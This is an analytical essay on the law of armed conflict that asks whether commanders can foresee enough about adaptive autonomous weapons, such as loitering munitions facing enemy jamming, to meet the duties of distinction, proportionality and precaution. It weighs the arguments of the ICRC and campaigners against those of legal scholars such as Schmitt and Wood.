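# Can commanders know enough to deploy autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably against enemy systems?

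## Autonomous weapons, legal reviews and the commander's decision

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, mostly against missiles, radars and warships. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons as to any other, and its duties fall on people. The commander, meaning the person who decides to use the weapon in a particular attack, must judge beforehand whether that attack is lawful. With most weapons, the commander can base this judgement on a fairly good idea of what the weapon will do. But some autonomous weapons adapt to what they encounter, and the enemy's systems adapt in turn. Lawyers, engineers and governments disagree about whether a commander can still know enough to make the judgement.

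### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most participants in the debate use some version of the definition above. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view and take as their model the US Defense Department's description of a weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, holds much the same view and explains how such weapons work in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or radio signals. The weapon compares these readings with a "target profile", a general description of a type of target, such as the radar signature of a class of military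 vehicle, and strikes if they match.

This process does not require artificial intelligence. A landmine is a crude autonomous weapon whose target profile is pressure or proximity. Guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship also qualify, as do anti-radiation missiles, which home in on enemy radar emissions. A missile that steers itself towards a target someone has already picked does not qualify, nor does a drone that only navigates on its own.

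Lundgren and Wood object that a definition this wide is of little use for most purposes. They propose adding terms case by case to specify how much autonomy a weapon has, in which functions, whether it is used against people or equipment, and whether it learns. The objection is fair when the question is what a commander can know, because a landmine and a drone that rewrites its own software both fit the standard definition, but their users are ignorant of quite different things.

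Governments have settled on similar language. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (the UN expert group) worked from 2024 to 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with indiscriminate or needlessly cruel effects. Its characterisation of these weapons depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its intended purpose, so a weapon built to destroy equipment still counts if it can kill. In a United Nations transcript of the September 2026 session, the chair distinguishes between two ways of sending a weapon against a group of targets. The attackers may pick out a particular formation themselves, or they may name only a class of targets and leave the weapon to select which objects within it to strike. In the second case, the weapon falls within the characterisation.

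The convention's 128 parties agreed on these elements on the night of 4 September 2026 (Italian Foreign Ministry, 2026), but the elements are not yet binding. In November the parties undertook to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They settled on this wording after Russia refused the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Apart from the older treaties on mines, therefore, only the general law of war applies to a commander who uses an autonomous weapon today.

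### What the user knows at launch

When a crew fires a guided missile at a radar, someone has already found the radar, checked that it is a radar, looked at what is around it and chosen when to fire. The crew may be wrong about any of this, but their beliefs are about a specific object at a specific place and time.

The user of an autonomous weapon has no such object in view. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) see the core problem as the environment triggering the weapon, so the user does not know or choose the specific target, timing and location of the strike, or at least not all three. The user knows more general facts, including the target profile, the area, the length of the operation and the number of warheads. The commander has to work out from these which strikes are possible, and then judge them all in advance.

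How much this matters depends largely on the setting. The ICRC reports that militaries typically use autonomous weapons where civilians are absent or kept out, that many of the weapons are fixed in place, and that a human operator who can intervene supervises almost all of them. Mines are the main exception. A sailor who switches on a ship's missile defence in open water does not know which missile it will hit first, but has little need to. The ICRC worries about a trend towards offensive weapons, swarms, more kinds of target and use in more crowded places.

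Three duties in the law of war give the commander's ignorance its legal importance:

- The duty to distinguish allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, never on civilians or civilian objects. A military objective is an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.
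- The duty to weigh civilian harm, which lawyers call proportionality, forbids an attack if the incidental harm to civilians that one may expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The comparison is between expectations, made before the attack, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach.
- The duty to take precautions requires everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low. It continues after launch: if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, or that the harm would be excessive, those responsible must do what they feasibly can to cancel or suspend the attack.

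None of these duties demands certainty, and how much foresight they do demand is itself part of the dispute.

### What a legal review tells a commander

Much of what a commander can foresee about a weapon comes from work that other people did years earlier. Part of that work is the legal review, in which a state checks, before adopting a new weapon, whether using it would break the law. The duty to conduct these reviews comes mainly from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that has joined the Protocol must, when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, determine whether its use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances" by the Protocol or any other international rule that binds the state.

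Military powers such as Türkiye and the United States have not joined the Protocol. At the September 2026 session, Türkiye's delegate stated that each state conducts the reviews according to its own obligations. The US Defense Department nevertheless reviews new weapons under its own rules. The ICRC considers reviews important for every state, party or not, because without them a state can hardly ensure that its forces are able to fight lawfully.

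According to the ICRC, reviewers must satisfy themselves that a weapon is lawful in its normal or expected circumstances and manner of use, but they do not try to imagine every possible misuse. They can reject the weapon, approve it, or approve it with restrictions, such as a ban on using it in towns. Approval does not establish that any particular attack is lawful, because someone can still use a lawful rifle to kill a civilian unlawfully. The law therefore distinguishes weapons that are indiscriminate by nature from attacks that are indiscriminate because of how, where or against what someone used an ordinary weapon.

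Even so, commanders used to learn a great deal from a review, for example of an unguided artillery shell. Engineers fire a few hundred shells on a range and measure how widely the impacts scatter at each distance, how far the fragments fly and how many fuses fail. Reviewers use those figures to decide whether gunners can direct the shell at a military objective at all. The armed forces then turn the same figures into range tables, safety distances and training for use in the field. The commander adds where the target is and who is nearby, which no range test could show. This division of labour works because a shell has almost no behaviour of its own. It leaves the barrel in wartime much as it did in the test, so the review remains true of every shell from the same production line.

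This depends on the weapon staying as it was when the engineers tested it, and on the circumstances of its use resembling those of the test. The second assumption was never entirely safe. The ICRC gives the example of precision-guided bombs, which are not autonomous weapons in its sense. An attacker who faces false GPS signals or smoke screens has to understand how the bomb's guidance works to judge whether it is still lawful to use. But this weakness is fairly easy to describe. A commander who learns that the enemy is falsifying GPS signals knows which part of the old test results to stop trusting, and can choose a laser-guided bomb instead.

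Landmines show that a weapon with a fixed, thoroughly tested design can still have very unpredictable effects. The mechanism is simple, and engineers can predict very well that a mine will explode under enough pressure. But no test can reveal who will step on it, perhaps years later. Predictability, meaning how well someone can foresee what will happen in given circumstances, therefore has to be assessed separately for a weapon's behaviour and for its effects.

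### The radar example

Suppose a commander wants to open a gap in the enemy's air defences and has 20 loitering munitions, small armed aircraft that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it and explode. The munitions will search a defined area for air-defence radars for one hour. The enemy has jammers, which drown out or distort signals, and decoys, which imitate a real radar's emissions. The area also contains civilian transmitters that a munition might mistake for radars, with up to 50 civilians nearby.

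These munitions are autonomous weapons under the chair's test because the commander has named a class of targets, air-defence radars, and the munitions select which radars to strike.

Military radars, like tanks, missiles and warships, are what lawyers call military objectives by nature. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts them with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but has returned to purely civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. An air-defence radar's legal status does not change that quickly, so if the munitions strike only such radars, the commander should have little difficulty meeting the duty to distinguish. But the munitions may still strike a civilian transmitter that resembles a radar to a sensor, and that transmitter remains a civilian object.

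The commander knows some limits before launch. If each munition can explode only once, there will be at most 20 strikes, all within the hour and, if navigation works, within the area. The commander also knows that at most 50 people are near the transmitters, but needs to know how much harm to expect as well. Suppose that a strike on one transmitter would kill or injure ten people. If the chance of that strike is one in a thousand, the expected harm is 0.01 casualties. If the chance is one in two, it is five casualties. The maximum is 50 in both cases, so a commander who has no idea which chance is nearer the truth can hardly weigh the harm against the value of the radars. Foreseeable indirect harm also matters, for instance if an emergency service depends on the transmitter, and the count of people nearby doesn't include it.

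### Three things that people call unpredictable

Discussions of autonomous weapons often run together three situations that leave a commander in very different positions.

A weapon may fail at random because a motor stops, a fuse does not work or a sensor has a defect. Tests can measure its reliability, which is how often it does what it is meant to do under stated conditions. If one munition in a hundred fails, the commander should expect 0.2 failures among 20, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Nobody can name the munition that will fail, but the commander can plan for the failure, as gunners plan for duds. This calculation assumes that failures are independent. Twenty copies of the same software may all make the same mistake about the same decoy, and then the rate of one in a hundred is a poor guide to how the group will perform. A measured rate also applies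 only to the stated conditions, which may differ from those in war. The ICRC notes that hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with enemy systems are more prevalent in war than in peacetime, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war.

In a different case, nobody can foresee the weapon's path, but its effects stay within known bounds. Suppose that the 20 munitions divide the search among themselves and swerve around jamming as they meet it. Even the designers could not say where a particular munition will be after 40 minutes. But if the sensors can reliably tell an air-defence radar from every civilian transmitter in the area, each munition will either hit a radar or find nothing and disarm itself at the end of the hour. Its effects are therefore predictable for the purposes of the law. A tracker dog is roughly similar, in that its handler cannot predict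 its route but may know very well what it will do when it finds someone.

The troubling case is the weapon whose effects are unknown. If the assumption about the sensors no longer holds, because jamming degrades the signals and some civilian transmitters look more like radars than they did in the tests, no one can say with confidence how often a munition will dive on a civilian transmitter. The commander then does not know which kinds of object the weapon may hit or roughly how often, and better motors would not provide that knowledge.

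The governments' drafts single out the weapons' effects. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a UN expert group's December 2025 draft that has since been replaced, contained a ban on using these weapons where their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. The ICRC asked states to keep the corresponding paragraph in the July 2026 draft, along with one requiring the weapons to function predictably and reliably. These requirements differ. The munitions that swerve around jamming could meet the one on effects, but whether they meet the one on functioning could be disputed.

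A weapon whose performance can be predicted only as a spread of probabilities could belong to either case. The ICRC observes that complex swarms may show emergent behaviour (patterns that arise from interactions among many units and that nobody programmed into any one of them), so users could predict their performance only as probabilities tied to anticipated conditions. The ICRC finds it hard to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such a system. But commanders lawfully use artillery shells, which also have a spread of probable effects. The more important difference is in the anticipated conditions. A shell's scatter depends mostly on wind, wear and powder, while the munitions' behaviour depends partly on the choices of an enemy trying to defeat them. Whether anyone can predict behaviour against such an opponent is a separate question.

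### Fixed software and software that learns

"Adaptive" is just as ambiguous. In the broad sense, a weapon is adaptive if its behaviour changes in response to the situation, which can happen in two ways.

With fixed software, the rule that connects what the weapon senses to what it does stays the same throughout the mission. The munition may still behave differently from moment to moment, because its inputs and stored data change. For example, it may store the position of a radar that has just gone silent and search there first, or climb when jamming grows stronger. Engineers who gave the same program the same inputs and stored data (and the same random numbers, if it uses any) would get the same behaviour again.

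Software that learns in use changes the rule it applies. If a certain signal repeatedly turned out to be a decoy during a munition's hour over the area, the software might alter its criteria for what counts as a radar. By minute 50, it could treat a civilian transmitter differently than it would have at minute 5 or did in any test.

Lundgren and Wood think that weapons that learn in real time almost certainly could not undergo the testing that lawful use requires. They therefore oppose making learning part of the definition of an autonomous weapon, because that would make the whole category illegal by definition, including the many weapons that do not learn. They are criticizing a definition by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, under which an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states and may also be able to change its "transition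 rules", which take it from one state to the next. Lundgren and Wood are persuasive about changing rules, but they go too far when they treat changing internal states as a bar to lawful use as well, because a munition that merely stores the location where it last detected a radar has already changed its internal state.

Governments have drawn a similar line. Under the December 2025 draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The word "significantly" leaves room for argument. In September 2026, Türkiye's delegate read the later version of the paragraph as not affecting autonomous functions, such as self-protection and navigation, that stay within parameters a human has already authorised.

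Many real systems are likely to fall in between. Engineers can train a program on recordings from last week's missions, freeze it and load it into the munitions overnight. It learns nothing in flight, but it is no longer the program that the reviewers examined, and experts disagree about whether a state can repeat its reviews fast enough to keep up. A frozen program may also be opaque to the people who use it if it is a neural network, which derives its criteria from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote down. The ICRC calls this opacity the "black-box" challenge. In the radar example, such a network could give the same answer every time engineers replayed a recorded signal, and the commander would still not know how it would classify a jammed signal that nobody had recorded.

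## The view that commanders cannot know enough

A commander who cannot tell how a munition will classify a jammed signal may still want to release it. Several humanitarian organisations, campaigners and scholars believe that the law forbids this for at least some autonomous weapons. They word the case differently, but at its strongest it has four steps:

1. The law of war requires a commander to judge the effects of an attack before launching it.
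2. To make that judgement, the commander must know how the weapon will act, at least well enough to foresee what it might strike and roughly how often.
3. Nobody can know this about a weapon whose behaviour is adaptive and nonlinear when it meets enemy systems that also adapt.
4. The commander therefore cannot make the judgement, and may not release the weapon.

A weapon is nonlinear if it responds out of proportion to a change in its input, so a small change can produce a very different outcome.

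### Support for the premises

Premise 1 rests on the duties to distinguish military targets from civilians, to weigh civilian harm and to take precautions, all of which apply before an attack. But lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins, and about whether a weapon that strikes five targets has carried out one attack or five. The ICRC counts each target struck as a separate attack, and holds that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because people have to make the legal judgements and activation is their last chance to do so. It cites in support the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine. On this reading, a commander activating a weapon must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes, such as civilians returning to the area.

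The knowledge in premise 2 is more modest than it may sound. Article 36, a British advocacy organisation named after the treaty provision on legal reviews, wants commanders to know what will fall within the weapon's target profile, including objects that nobody intends to hit, but does not expect them to be programmers. The ICRC also wants them to know how the sensors work, how the weapon may fail, and how it reacts to deception and countermeasures. In the ICRC's view, a commander who activates a weapon against military vehicles without knowing what else could trigger it has already launched an indiscriminate attack, because this is "tantamount to blind firing". Neither organisation requires anyone to foresee the weapon's route.

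The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and the radar example shows how that premise could be true. Suppose the software scores every signal from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles an air-defence radar, and a munition attacks at 0.80 or above. In tests, a civilian transmitter scored 0.78. Over the battlefield, jamming distorts its signal slightly and the score rises to 0.81, so a change of only 0.03 causes the munition to attack. If the munitions share their detections, others may follow. An enemy who notices where they are going can then adjust the jamming to lure more of them away from the real radars.

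The commander cannot work out the expected harm because no one knows how often jamming will push a transmitter over the threshold. The enemy chooses how to jam, perhaps after studying captured munitions, so a rate measured last month may not hold next week.

Armed forces also have reasons to use autonomy where prediction is hardest. *Algorithmic fog of war*, a study of opaque AI under the law of war, points out that autonomy is most valuable where the enemy jams communications or where people react too slowly. These settings are often unmapped, crowded and hostile, so they require flexible software, the kind that people find hardest to interpret. Designers may also add random behaviour so that the enemy cannot learn and exploit a weapon's patterns.

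The campaign page *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* extends this last possibility to autonomous weapons in general, calling them "unpredictable by design". That is untrue of a ship's missile defence or a landmine. Where designers do add randomness, it may affect only the weapon's route, but premise 3 depends on uncertainty about targets.

### How the argument developed

Wendell Wallach, an American ethicist of technology, presented the technical half of the argument to governments on 12 April 2016, at a United Nations meeting in Geneva that 94 states attended. Wallach told the delegates that others already expected these weapons to behave unpredictably on occasion, and later described the technical points as fairly well understood among AI and robotics engineers. But in the talk Wallach gave diplomats a connected account of why the weapons would behave unpredictably, and the meeting's chair,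 the German ambassador Michael Biontino, circulated a longer version to all the convention's member states.

In the talk *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Wallach (2016) observes that engineers used to judge weapons by their reliability, which no longer suffices for machines with some capacity to learn. Wallach treats autonomous weapons as complex adaptive systems, whose many parts adjust to one another and to their surroundings. Such systems can pass a tipping point and reorganise themselves, or show patterns that nobody can explain. Only exhaustive testing could reveal whether a given system will do this, and no military can afford it, because each corrected error or new feature may change the system's behaviour and require another round of tests. Wallach considers retesting impossible if the software learns in use.

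Wallach expanded on this in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", failures that are bound to happen in very complex systems even when nobody does anything wrong. Some happen because operators misunderstand what a machine is doing. In December 1999 a Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, landed and then veered off the runway amid confusion, suffering $5.3 million of damage with no enemy involved. Wallach also considers formal verification, which is mathematical proof that software meets its specification. Existing methods would not cover weapons that learn or plan in complicated settings, but Wallach accepts that better ones may appear, so premise 3 is partly a claim about current engineering.

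Wallach was arguing mainly about risk, defined in the talk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences. Wallach emphasizes autonomous weapons that could launch nuclear warheads because the consequences would be so grave that even a small probability is too much. This argument alone does not show that a commander who releases 20 small munitions breaks the law. Wallach warns that even a low-risk autonomous weapon "will occasionally kill non-combatants", but so will artillery, which the law permits. Showing that a release was unlawful required connecting the engineering to the commander's duties.

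Researchers at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) did some of this work. In the same month as Wallach's talk, UNIDIR held an expert meeting on accidents with autonomous weapons. Wallach took part, as did Neil Davison, who later co-wrote the study by Boulanin and colleagues on limits to autonomy. Four years later, Holland Michel (2020) asked in *The Black Box, Unlocked* what it means for military AI to be predictable and understandable, how much of each a given use requires, and how to ensure it. UNIDIR wrote in *Mystery Machines*, its press release for the report, that the role of these qualities in complying with existing law was still unclear.

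In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) summarise findings that a weapon's predictability depends on who uses it and where, as well as on the machine itself. A trained crew over open water may be able to foresee what a munition will do when an untrained crew over a city could not. Hidden interactions, inside the weapon or between it and other systems, can also set off unintended feedback loops. A legal reviewer would therefore have to model how the weapon might fail and what would follow. The reviewer would also need evidence that the weapon will behave in the field as it did in tests, but engineers do not yet have agreed measures for this.

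UNIDIR's work also raises a difficulty for the argument. When it released a later report on faulty and misleading data, UNIDIR quoted Holland Michel's conclusion that autonomous systems have failure modes that are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". If testing gave a commander no specific reason to expect a failure, it is hard to blame the commander for not foreseeing it. Yet the commander knew that every autonomous system fails somehow, and perhaps should have expected some kind of harm. Spazian and colleagues call this the "known unknowns" paradox. It matters because the duty to weigh civilian harm concerns expected harm, so complete ignorance might seem to excuse an attack. The ICRC's comparison with blind firing offers a reply, since not being able to see the victim does not excuse a person who shoots into the dark. This reply is strongest when the commander knows the evidence has a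 gap, and weaker when the tests looked complete and nobody had imagined the failure.

The ICRC combined the technical and legal parts of the argument. In its first full position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2021) attributed their risks to "difficulties in anticipating and limiting their effects". The current version of its position paper, from December 2025, states all the argument's premises and distinguishes two ways in which an unpredictable weapon breaks existing law. If the weapon's design prevents any user from understanding, predicting or explaining what it does, the weapon is indiscriminate by nature and nobody may use it anywhere. If the design is acceptable but a commander cannot foresee the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, that attack is indiscriminate. The ICRC expects the first group to include weapons with software that learns after activation,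 and probably some complex swarms.

The test in both cases is whether users can predict the effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". This softens the paper's demand that commanders ensure the lawfulness of "any and all possible strikes". No weapon could meet that demand literally, since any missile can stray. In a shorter paper published in June, the ICRC (2026) used stronger language, writing that AI "exponentially increases unpredictability", particularly non-deterministic AI, which may respond differently to the same input.

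In August 2026 the ICRC said the governments' draft ban on using weapons whose effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" would put into practice the existing rules on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. On that view, a commander who uses such a weapon today is already breaking the law, even without a new treaty.

Campaigners for a ban took up predictability because they were concerned about human control. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued for a preemptive ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control over each attack. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of advocacy groups now called Stop Killer Robots, and recorded its part in the meeting that Wallach addressed (Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities*). In January 2026 Human Rights Watch told governments that it agreed with Stop Killer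 Robots' comments. It asked governments to restore a requirement that effects be adequately predictable, arguing that human control would not otherwise be meaningful.

Recent writers have added cases from the war in Ukraine. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and it flew without any link to its operators. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering there. As the argument describes, the operators had chosen a category of target and not these victims. But anyone who sends an explosive drone at fuel tanks near civilians can foresee the danger without understanding its software, so the case gives little support to premise 3. In an earlier incident near Bakhmut, ten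 autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers, and the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area, "we know everything will be dead". If that is accurate, the effects were predictable, and the legal question is whether the drones could spare anyone the law protects.

### A strong and a moderate version

Supporters of the argument differ on how much it rules out. In the strong version, no weapon of this kind may be used. In the moderate version, the law prohibits only weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, whether because of the weapon's design or the circumstances of a particular attack.

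Suppose that nobody can foresee how the 20 munitions in the radar example will adapt to jamming. Supporters of the moderate and strong versions would both forbid releasing them over a town full of transmitters. They would disagree about releasing them over a stretch of sea where the only objects they could strike are enemy warships with air-defence radars. A supporter of the moderate version can accept that attack, provided the munitions stay in the area. A supporter of the strong version rejects it, and so has to explain why unpredictable behaviour is unlawful even when every possible strike would be lawful.

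| Who | Version | What they would ban |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch in 2016 | Strong | All weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control over each attack |
| Wallach | Strong, with exceptions | Most lethal autonomous weapons, above all those that could launch nuclear warheads or alter their own programming; missile defences would be exempt |
| Human Rights Watch in 2026 | Between the two | Weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control, and weapons that target people |
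| ICRC | Moderate | Weapons whose functioning and effects users cannot understand, predict and explain; separately, weapons that target people |
| Article 36 | Moderate | Weapons that their operators cannot effectively understand |

None of the broadest proposed bans rests on unpredictability alone. Premise 3 concerns adaptive weapons that face adapting enemies, so it gives no reason to ban a simple weapon with fixed software in a quiet setting. Human Rights Watch and Wallach add moral objections to machines that make life-and-death decisions, which would cover such a weapon. The ICRC also proposes a ban on weapons that target people, largely for reasons other than unpredictability, such as the difficulty of recognising a soldier who is surrendering. It proposes limits on targets, time and place for the weapons it would still allow.

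Not everyone who supports the moderate version calls for a ban. Spazian and colleagues think that weapons that carry out every step of a mission autonomously are probably unlawful, but that limited autonomy in specific tasks and conditions could be lawful. *Algorithmic fog of war* concludes that fully opaque AI could violate the law, and urges states to balance performance against transparency.

### The premises that critics reject

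Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, although lawyers differ over when an attack begins. Those who believe reasonable judgement is enough deny premise 2. They hold that a commander must judge reasonably on the information available, and that the law does not require detailed foresight of the weapon's behaviour. People who would rely on limits to area, time and targets also deny it, because they think a commander can foresee the effects well enough from the setting.

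Those who rely on repeated legal reviews accept premise 2 but deny premise 3, because they expect new tests to supply the knowledge as the weapon and the enemy change. Supporters of simulation also deny premise 3, though Stop Killer Robots disagrees with them. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) denies premise 3 for some weapons. It holds that engineers can make autonomous weapons highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful tasks, and doubts that a focus on predictability would prevent many of the worst outcomes.

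## The view that reasonable judgement is enough

Those who reject premise 2 argue that the law of war requires a reasonable decision based on the information available at the time, whatever the weapon, and has never required certainty. A gunner cannot say exactly where a shell will land, and an officer cannot say exactly what a platoon will do under fire, yet both may lawfully attack.

On this view, doubt about how a weapon will behave is a matter of degree. A commander can use a very predictable weapon in many places and a less predictable one in fewer. If the doubt is too great for a particular attack, the commander must not launch it. An adaptive munition may leave more doubt than a shell, but the commander has to make the same judgement about both, so autonomous weapons change nothing in principle.

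### How supporters make the case

Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, set out this position in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013). The article answers a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban. Schmitt accuses the organisation of confusing unlawful weapons with the unlawful use of lawful ones. His example is the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. They were too inaccurate to reliably hit a chosen military target in a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful, but Iraq could lawfully use them against troops in open desert. Schmitt applies the same reasoning to an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian at all. A commander may send it against tanks in an empty desert, but sending it where soldiers and civilians mix would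 be a war crime.

Schmitt also argues that a weapon isn't unlawful just because an enemy can fool it. Fighters have posed as civilians for centuries to escape weapons that people aim, and nobody concludes that those weapons are unlawful. If a successful trick could make a weapon unlawful, enemies would have a strong reason to use it. This argument is persuasive about disguise, which leads an attacker to spare a real target, but in the radar example jamming makes a civilian transmitter look like a target. Schmitt also compares a malfunctioning autonomous weapon to a missile that loses its guidance. That comparison doesn't help here, because a munition that dives on the transmitter after its score has passed the threshold is working as designed.

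In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) accept that a complex weapon may be impossible to predict fully, and that people may be unable to follow its reasoning or even reconstruct afterwards what it did. They doubt that this matters much, because people who operate highly automated equipment today often have little idea how its software reaches a result but know in general what it can and cannot do.

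Anderson and colleagues also anticipate the objection that an unpredictable weapon is "uncontrolled" and therefore unlawful, as biological weapons are. They reply that the rule concerns harmful effects that nobody can contain, such as the spread of a virus, not every weapon whose decisions nobody can foresee. That is a good answer for munitions that take unpredictable routes to enemy radars. It is weaker if nobody can foresee what the munitions will strike, because hitting a civilian transmitter is itself a harmful effect.

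Anderson and colleagues' list of risks includes unpredictable effects when autonomous weapons "engage each other", which is the risk that premise 3 is about. They then argue that artillery and missiles carry many of the same risks, and they name malfunction, misuse and a greater readiness to use force, but not this one.

Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and laws of war, makes the most recent version of the case in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*. He thinks commanders should ask whether a weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission rather than whether it is predictable in general. They need to know what it does reliably, what it does badly, and whether either is likely to lead it to an unlawful target.

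Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside and a few dozen office workers next door. Destroying it would be important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers, but also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a broom for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that the commander may use the drone, and normally must, since the law requires the less harmful of two feasible means.

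The commander in this example knows roughly how many mistakes the drone will make. Even if the commander did not know this, the drone would still be the better choice as long as it could not leave the building, because at worst it would kill the same people as the bomb. If it could fly into the offices next door, the commander would need to know how likely that was.

Another objection is that the drone, unlike the bomb, picks out individual civilians and shoots them, which looks like a breach of the duty to distinguish. Wood answers that a drone is not an agent and cannot attack anyone, so the only attack is the commander's, which is directed at the command centre. The ICRC, which counts each target struck as a separate attack, would presumably disagree. The reply is also harder to use in the radar example, because Wood's commander has chosen a specific building, while the radar commander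 has named a class of objects in an area and has not found any particular radar.

Wood's defence does not cover weapons that must by definition be able to learn, which a footnote excludes. It concerns a broader class that contains many "extremely predictable" weapons. Wood says that partly random, AI-enabled weapons are not totally unpredictable, because people can constrain them through their design, settings and ammunition, but does not work through a case in which the enemy adapts.

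### Comparisons with older weapons

The simplest comparison is with artillery, which Anderson and colleagues name among the weapons that share the risks of autonomous ones. Wood points out that a shell may drift unforeseeably after firing. But gunners know from range tests how often shells drift and how far, and the wind, unlike an enemy, does not adapt to defeat them.

With a munition, the enemy chooses some of the conditions that determine the error rate. Suppose tests show that a munition attacks a civilian transmitter on one in 1,000 passes without jamming, and on one in five under a certain kind of jamming. The overall rate is about 2 per cent if the enemy jams a tenth of the time (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2), and about 18 per cent if the enemy jams nine-tenths of the time (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.2).

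A cautious commander could assume constant jamming and plan for 20 per cent, which would count as reasonable judgement on this view. This approach fails if the enemy has a kind of jamming that nobody has tested, because the commander then has no worst-case figure to plan for, other than assuming that every pass ends in a strike.

Commanders do not always need exact rates, as Schmitt's Scud example shows. Nobody needed a precise figure to see that the missile could not reliably hit a barracks in a city. Similarly, a commander may know too little about the munitions to calculate the expected harm but enough to see that they should not be used in a crowded town. Such rough knowledge is more useful for ruling out attacks than for justifying them.

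Homing weapons that find a target after launch, such as anti-radiation missiles and some anti-tank weapons, are a closer match. The comparison does not extend to "fire and forget" missiles, which Schmitt sets apart because they pursue a target that the pilot has already identified. Wood acknowledges that anti-radiation missiles may home in on a civilian radar station, and that anti-tank weapons which detect sound or ground vibrations may strike farm or construction machinery. Wood considers these mistakes fairly predictable if the weapon is reliable, since the commander can find out whether there are bulldozers in the area.

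Adapting opponents are not new, since an enemy can also try to deceive these weapons, for instance by switching a radar off. But a weapon's criteria for selecting targets can now be harder to describe. If a missile homes in on emissions within a certain band of frequencies, the commander knows what else to look for on the map. A neural network trained on recorded signals may have no such description. A commander could know the position of every civilian transmitter and still not know which of them would resemble a radar under jamming. A munition with simple, fixed criteria is comparable to the missile, and it is hard to see why the law should treat the two differently.

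Naval mines are an old example of a weapon whose user cannot know what it will hit. Anderson and colleagues mention them but leave them out of their argument because a mine is triggered by a passing ship and does not select among possible targets. The comparison would not help them much. A moored mine stays where sailors laid it, so they can warn other ships to avoid the area. If mines are a precedent, they also support special rules, because states decided not to rely on the general duties alone. A Hague convention of 1907 forbids moored contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose, and later treaties restrict land mines and ban anti-personnel mines for the states that joined.

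### Comparisons with soldiers

Commanders also send people into battle without knowing exactly what they will do. Anderson and colleagues emphasise the limits of human senses and the panic, anger and desire for revenge that lead soldiers to harm civilians. Schmitt adds two incidents. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American F-15 pilots flew close to two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down.

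These incidents show that a human decision does not guarantee a correct identification, but they are poor evidence that a machine would choose targets better. The computers on the *Vincennes* measured whether an aircraft was climbing, which is much easier than recognising a radar through jamming. We also cannot tell from two disasters how often trained crews make such mistakes, and a fair comparison would need that rate for both people and machines.

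A commander's grounds for predicting how soldiers will behave do not apply to a munition. An officer who orders a platoon to destroy the radars on a hill need not tell it to spare the village's telephone mast, because the soldiers have had similar training and understand the order's purpose. A soldier who sees an unfamiliar aerial can also hold fire and ask. Soldiers may still make mistakes, but officers have long experience of the mistakes that tired or frightened people make. That experience does not help them foresee that a small distortion will raise a transmitter's score from 0.78 to 0.81.

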